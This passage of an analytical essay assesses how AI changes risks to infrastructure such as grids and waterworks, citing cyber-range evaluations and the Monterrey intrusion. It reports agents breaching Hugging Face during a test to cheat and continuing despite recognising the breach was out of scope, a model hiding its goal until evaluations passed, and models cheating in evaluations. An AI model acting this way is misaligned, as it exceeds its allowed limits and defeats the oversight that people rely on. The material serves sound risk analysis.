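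Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 wants to cause mass death, that one in 100,000 has the skill, and that skill and motive are unrelated. About one of the world's eight billion people would have both. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, about 800 would. They would still have to make a serious attempt and get past barriers and buffers. They would still have bodies and usually families, so the police could threaten them as before.

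Skilled people may rarely want mass destruction because learning takes years, during which they also gain a career, colleagues and a reputation to lose. Patient and disciplined people may also be less drawn to violence. An AI acting for itself is different because it acquires its skill in training, which gives it no career and does not necessarily give it a conscience. The human pattern is no reason to expect a skilled AI to be harmless or to want destruction, since its aims depend on how people trained it.

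### Harm without a wish to destroy

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test by OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents mainly sought information that would help them cheat on the test. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, which suggests disregard for limits more than a wish to do damage. The inquiry did not examine whether they would have done worse harm.

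An AI could misuse a destructive lever for similarly ordinary reasons. If a company told it to keep a chemical plant at full output, it might disable an alarm that kept interrupting production. In the game between humans and AIs, the AIs attack because people might switch them off and because both sides want the same resources, not out of hatred.

Deterrence works poorly against unforeseen harm. An AI that does not foresee an explosion at a plant has no reason to weigh the punishment for causing one. A threat could still discourage it from disabling alarms, but only if somebody had forbidden that and could detect it, whereas a relief valve protects the plant regardless of what the AI intended.

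The product of four factors from the first section therefore needs a correction for AI. Its second factor, the share of adversaries who want mass harm, should also include AIs whose aims would lead them to cause it as a side effect, and that share could be larger.

### Many agents and identical copies

Even a rare motive matters if there are enough agents. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of trying to misuse a lever, the chance that at least one does so is

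**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 percent chance of attempting the harm, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will. With 5,000 agents, the chance is over 99 percent. The chance that at least one agent causes the harm is lower, because attempts can fail. For 1,000 agents, it is about 2 percent if 2 percent of attempts succeed, and about 39 percent if half do.

Testing cannot easily rule out such a small chance. If 1,000 independent tests produce no bad actions, the previous section's formula for a run of failures gives an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the chance that an agent acts badly. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents acts badly is 95 percent. An AI may also behave differently in tests. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately made a model misaligned, and the model reasoned that it should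 hide its goal until it had passed its evaluations.

The calculation assumes that agents' decisions are uncorrelated. This is roughly true of unconnected people, but identical copies of an AI in the same situation would tend to make the same decision, and in the extreme case either all of them would act or none would.

| 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of acting | Chance that any act | How many act if any do | Average number acting |
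|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | Usually one or two | 1 |
| Identical, in the same situation | 0.1% | All 1,000 | 1 |

If the copies are identical, an attempt is much less likely but would be far larger. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies that share goals and can coordinate are best regarded as a single actor. Real copies would usually fall between the two rows, because they work on different tasks and receive different information. They can also influence one another. Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had found a way to exchange messages, and Wijk and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the agents active on the agents' message board during the attack joined in.

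The two-person rule, which guards against human insiders, is weaker when both parties are copies of the same AI. If one copy proposes a dangerous command, the copy that has to approve it may share whatever fault led the first to propose it. A person or a differently trained AI would be a better check, provided they could understand the command and had time to refuse it.

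## Whether AI removes the limits of skill, labour and time

An AI that had no reason to hold back would still have to be able to carry out an attack. Most of the human adversaries in the earlier cases were short of at least one of four things:

- *Expert labour.* Attacking a grid takes people who can break into networks, write tools and operate industrial equipment, and few people can do all three. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and money but lacked the practical skill to make a biological weapon.
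- *Knowledge of the particular plant.* Two waterworks may use the same controller for different jobs, so an attacker has to learn what each pump and valve does at that site.
- *Months of preparation.* Sandworm spent 19 months preparing a blackout that lasted six hours.
- *Hands on site.* Someone has to plant the bomb, turn the manual valve or carry the device through the gate.

AI already supplies a good deal of the expert labour, at least for breaking into office networks, and it shortens the preparation. It can read a plant's manuals and drawings quickly, but it has to obtain them first, and it cannot do any physical work an attack requires.

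### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, unknown hackers broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit Security recovered the hackers' files, and Dragos helped it analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 of these files, mostly attack scripts that AI had written.

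Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while the GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which Claude kept revising as parts failed. Claude also built a system for controlling hijacked computers, which went from basic to professional in two days. All the techniques were publicly known. Dragos estimates that the AI did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

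In January the hackers had Claude survey the utility's office network. It found a server running an industrial gateway, software that connects the plant's equipment to the office network and lets staff monitor and control it from a web page. Nobody had told Claude to look for one, and Dragos saw no sign that the hackers knew much about industrial equipment or had planned to attack it. Claude identified the gateway as a possible way into the water system and rated it a valuable target. The login page asked only for a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the hackers reached the operational technology (OT) by any other route.

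An ordinary password stopped the attempt, as one had at some of the Polish wind farms. But a thief looking for government records would normally have no reason to notice a pump controller, and might not recognise one. AI can remove that ignorance, which has given utilities some protection. This could raise the share of adversaries who try, one of the four factors in the product, although a thief who learns he has found a waterworks still needs a reason to damage it.

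The case provides little evidence about the harder stages that follow a successful login. Dragos says the models added no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that it has not seen hackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. People directed the Monterrey attack throughout. The comparison with days or weeks of human work is also Dragos's judgement, since no human team attacked the same network without AI.

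### Attacks on practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far they can get in attacking a computer network on their own. It builds practice networks, called cyber ranges, with planted weaknesses. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

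In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. In June Anthropic published AISI's results for a successor, Mythos 5, and for a third range, "Doing Life".

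| Range | Simulated target | Mythos Preview, best result | GPT-5.5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network without defences | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 | Not solved | Not solved |
| Doing Life | Company network with basic defences | Not solved | Not reported | Not solved |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, because a model that succeeds in 3 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

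The industrial range matters most for power stations and waterworks, but its results are the hardest to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's office network in April, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Mythos 5 got further into the industrial part but reached only two of its seven milestones. AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5, and later ones might have done better. Anthropic released stronger models in September, which it says match or exceed Mythos 5 on its own hacking tests, but by late November AISI had listed no newer blog post about the range. The published industrial results may therefore understate what the best models could do by late November.

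A practice network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. In AISI's tests, the model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. A model that completes the attack in 30 percent of tries would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. In a real company, the first failed try might alert staff and end the attack.

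"Doing Life" shows the effect of a few ordinary precautions. Every computer has antivirus software, outdated protocols are disabled, and computers must sign their messages so that an intruder can't alter them in transit. Nobody actively defends this network either. No model had completed all 23 steps by June, but the best attempts reached step 21.

AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so some scores may overstate skill. But AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each attempt on a range, and the best models were still improving when they reached the limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing could probably get better results.

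AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two strongest models it tested that spring were ahead of the trend. But the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so these tests don't show whether a model could carry out an operation that takes months of work, as Sandworm's did.

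### Targets that nobody bothered to attack

AISI deliberately left its first practice networks undefended, but many real organisations are not much better protected. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that most of these organisations have been safe because nobody bothered to attack them. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40 percent used two-factor login.

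They argue that before AI, an attack took up a skilled person's time, and skilled attackers were far fewer than vulnerable companies. Many people with the right skills could earn a good living legally, and attackers risked arrest. Attackers therefore picked only targets they expected to be worth the effort.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hacker has a 10 percent chance of getting a $20,000 ransom from a small company, worth $2,000 on average. If the attack costs $5,000 in skilled labour, the hacker leaves the company alone however bad its security is. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the company and thousands like it become good targets, even though their defences haven't changed.

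Murphy and Stone also expect AI to increase attacks by letting people with little technical knowledge carry them out and by making attackers harder to identify. They reason that AI can write new tools for each attack and leaves fewer traces of a person's habits and working hours. This would weaken deterrence as well as the limits on labour.

They also consider that attackers may have held back to avoid provoking governments, which is close to Newman's view of the "cyberattack overhang". They reply that such restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers cannot reliably predict the damage they will do. The alleged hackers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said in 2021 that they had not meant to cause widespread fuel shortages.

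The economic argument fits criminals much better than saboteurs. Nobody earns a ransom from a blackout that cannot be reversed, so making attacks easier produces more sabotage only if some people already want it and lacked the means. But more extortion means more intrusions into utilities, and the pipeline case suggests how an intrusion could accidentally cause a shortage. The attacks on American waterworks in July 2026 fit the idea of safety through neglect, since many of the utilities had been exposed for years before someone with a motive went looking.

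Lohn is more cautious about which side gains. He collected nine arguments that hacking favours the attacker, nine that it favours the defender, and 48 claims by Jason Healey and colleagues about the character of cyber conflict. He considered how AI at different levels of ability might change each one. He identified 44 expected effects but no overall winner, and he calls the individual assessments preliminary.

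Some of his 18 arguments about attack and defence matter more than others for destructive levers. Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to strike and when. But attacks take time, defenders can watch their own networks, and defence can be resilient. AI most weakens the argument about time, as the speed of the Monterrey intrusion suggests. It weakens the argument about resilience less, because a reserve power station or a tank of clean water works equally well however fast the attacker is.

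Lohn also observes that critical infrastructure systems are complex, varied and numerous, which makes it hard to defend them all well. The variety hinders attackers too. Someone who has spent a year learning one power station knows only part of what they need to attack the next. If AI made that learning quick and easy, attackers would benefit more than defenders, who already know their own plants.

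### A hundred times as many attempts

Cheaper labour could make attacks more frequent even if it made none of them better. Suppose adversaries make one serious attempt a decade, each with a 2 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.02 per decade, or one every 500 years. With a hundred times as many attempts, it is 2 per decade, and the chance of at least one success in a decade is about 87 percent.

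This calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, but if a buffer stops every attack of a certain kind, a hundred attempts achieve no more than one. Poland's grid had enough spare capacity on the day of the attack to lose all 30 wind and solar farms, so disconnecting them again under the same conditions would not have caused a blackout. The password guesses at Monterrey are a smaller example, since repeating a list that doesn't contain the right password is useless.

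The difficult case is when nobody knows whether the buffer works. Suppose there is a 98 percent chance that it stops every attack of this kind and a 2 percent chance that it stops none.

| Source of the success rate | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds | Expected successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, separately each time | 2% | 87% | 2 |
| Doubt about whether the buffer works | 2% | 2% | 2 |
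| A buffer that certainly works | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A single attempt is equally dangerous in the first two rows. Over a hundred attempts, at least one success is very likely if luck decides each one, but still unlikely if they all depend on the buffer. If the buffer is faulty, every attempt succeeds, though in practice defenders would probably repair it after the first few. There are too few serious attempts in the historical record to tell which row describes a real power grid.

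The extra labour could also make a single attack larger. Grid reserves that cover the loss of 30 small sites may not cover the loss of 300, so one attack on 300 sites could cause a blackout even if ten separate attacks on 30 sites each would all fail. Under Maschmeyer's trilemma, an attacker who enters more systems needs more time or loses control. AI labour would ease the shortage of time, but each additional system would still give someone another chance to notice the intrusion.

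### AI on the defending side

Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to search a test copy of its own research platform for security flaws, and found several real ones, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Anthropic describes how researchers at PNNL, an American national laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a model of computer-controlled physical equipment. Defenders can then change something and repeat the attack to see whether the change helped.

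Companies report large savings in time. The security company Palo Alto Networks claims that the newest models did a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI warns that such reports do not prove that Mythos Preview was a great leap, because earlier models might have found the same flaws. This casts doubt on how new the ability is more than on whether it is useful.

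Whether faster searching helps attackers or defenders depends on how much each side does. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 finding by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that when both sides invest little, extra investment tends to help the attacker, and when both invest a lot, it helps the defender. A simple model shows why. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability *d*. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

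**N × a × (1 − d)**

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 percent of 10 flaws, the attacker can use 0.9 of them on average. That number rises to 2.5 if both find half, then falls to 0.9 if both find 90 percent and to about 0.1 if both find 99 percent. But if AI raises the attacker's share to 90 percent while the defender's stays at 10 percent, the attacker can use 8.1 flaws.

A large technology company may already be past the peak, where better searching favours defence. A waterworks with one part-time IT worker resembles the last case. The model also leaves out new flaws, which any software update can introduce, and flaws that defenders find but don't fix.

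The Equifax breach of 2017 shows how badly that assumption can fail. The American government alerted the company to a serious flaw in March, and within days its staff thought they had fixed it, but they had missed one old application. Hackers began exploiting the flaw there in May, and the company took another 76 days to notice. AI might have found the forgotten application sooner. Repairs at a power station are often slower, because updating a controller can mean stopping the equipment it runs.

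### Physical limits and the need for people

However skilled an AI is, it cannot reprogram a mechanical relief valve, turn a manual valve like the one at Doel or climb a substation fence. It could get people to do the physical work by paying or deceiving them, but accomplices can ask questions, make mistakes or go to the police. The barriers that hold back human plotters therefore apply more strongly to an AI's plan the more people it needs.

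An AI that acts to keep itself running also depends on some of the systems it might attack. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians, and the factories that make the parts need them too. This dependence would give such an AI a reason not to bring down an entire economy. It protects a single city much less, since a blackout in London would not shut down a data centre in Texas.

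In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American research organisation RAND examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate overheating of the climate. On nuclear war, RAND found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction," as quoted in The Sociable. To cause extinction through disease, an AI would have to obtain or design a pathogen, produce it, turn it into a weapon and release it, and then take further steps against the survivors.

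RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

A RAND scientist who worked on the study writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more tangible dangers than "AI doom". The four requirements support some of that scepticism, since human maintainers are hard to do without. But extinction is far harder to cause than a disaster at a chemical plant. To black out a region for weeks, an AI would need control of physical systems and probably some concealment. It would not need to survive without people, because nearly everyone would still be alive to run the data centres. The attack on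 Hugging Face suggests that it need not intend harm either.

Biology tests of Mythos 5 show the limits of knowledge alone. Two-person teams used the model for two days on a harmless plant-disease problem, and expert graders judged the output to be worth 40 to 95 working days. Teams of general biologists did better overall than teams of subject specialists. But other reviewers found that the model underestimated how failures accumulate in laboratory work, and Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. Such a model would have given Aum Shinrikyo a great deal of expert advice, but the group's members would still have had to grow the bacteria.

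### Limits that had weakened by late 2026

AI had eased the shortage of expert labour more than the other limits. AISI found that the best models in 2023 could do hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience, and that in 2025 models began completing tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

Developers try to keep this skill from attackers. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the general public only in a version with filters, called Fable 5. In one test of attacks on browser software, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. The company considers them extremely difficult to bypass, though not impossible. But anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's filters. AISI estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, restricting a new model delays the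 spread of its skills by months. Filters on public access may also do little to stop a misaligned AI running inside its developer's own systems.

Preparation time has shortened for the early part of an attack, in which hackers explore an office network and build their tools. There is much less evidence about the later part. Sandworm spent months learning to operate Ukrainian control systems. The "Cooling Tower" test partly imitates this kind of work, and only one model has completed the test.

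Knowledge of the particular plant was still scarce, because much of it is not public. Volt Typhoon had to steal it from American utilities, and got some of its access from a second group. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which draws on Dragos's research, describes a wider shift towards such pairs, in which one group specialises in breaking in and the other in industrial controls. Groups would not need to divide the work this way if one could easily do both jobs. An AI might replace the specialists once someone had stolen the plant's files, but nobody has publicly documented an AI using such files to cause physical damage at a real plant.

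AI has barely changed the need for people on site in attacks that require explosives, tools or a manual valve. It has therefore made some levers much easier to attack than others. A small waterworks whose controls have a web login faces more capable intruders than it did in 2023, while breaching a large dam still takes explosives and people to place them.
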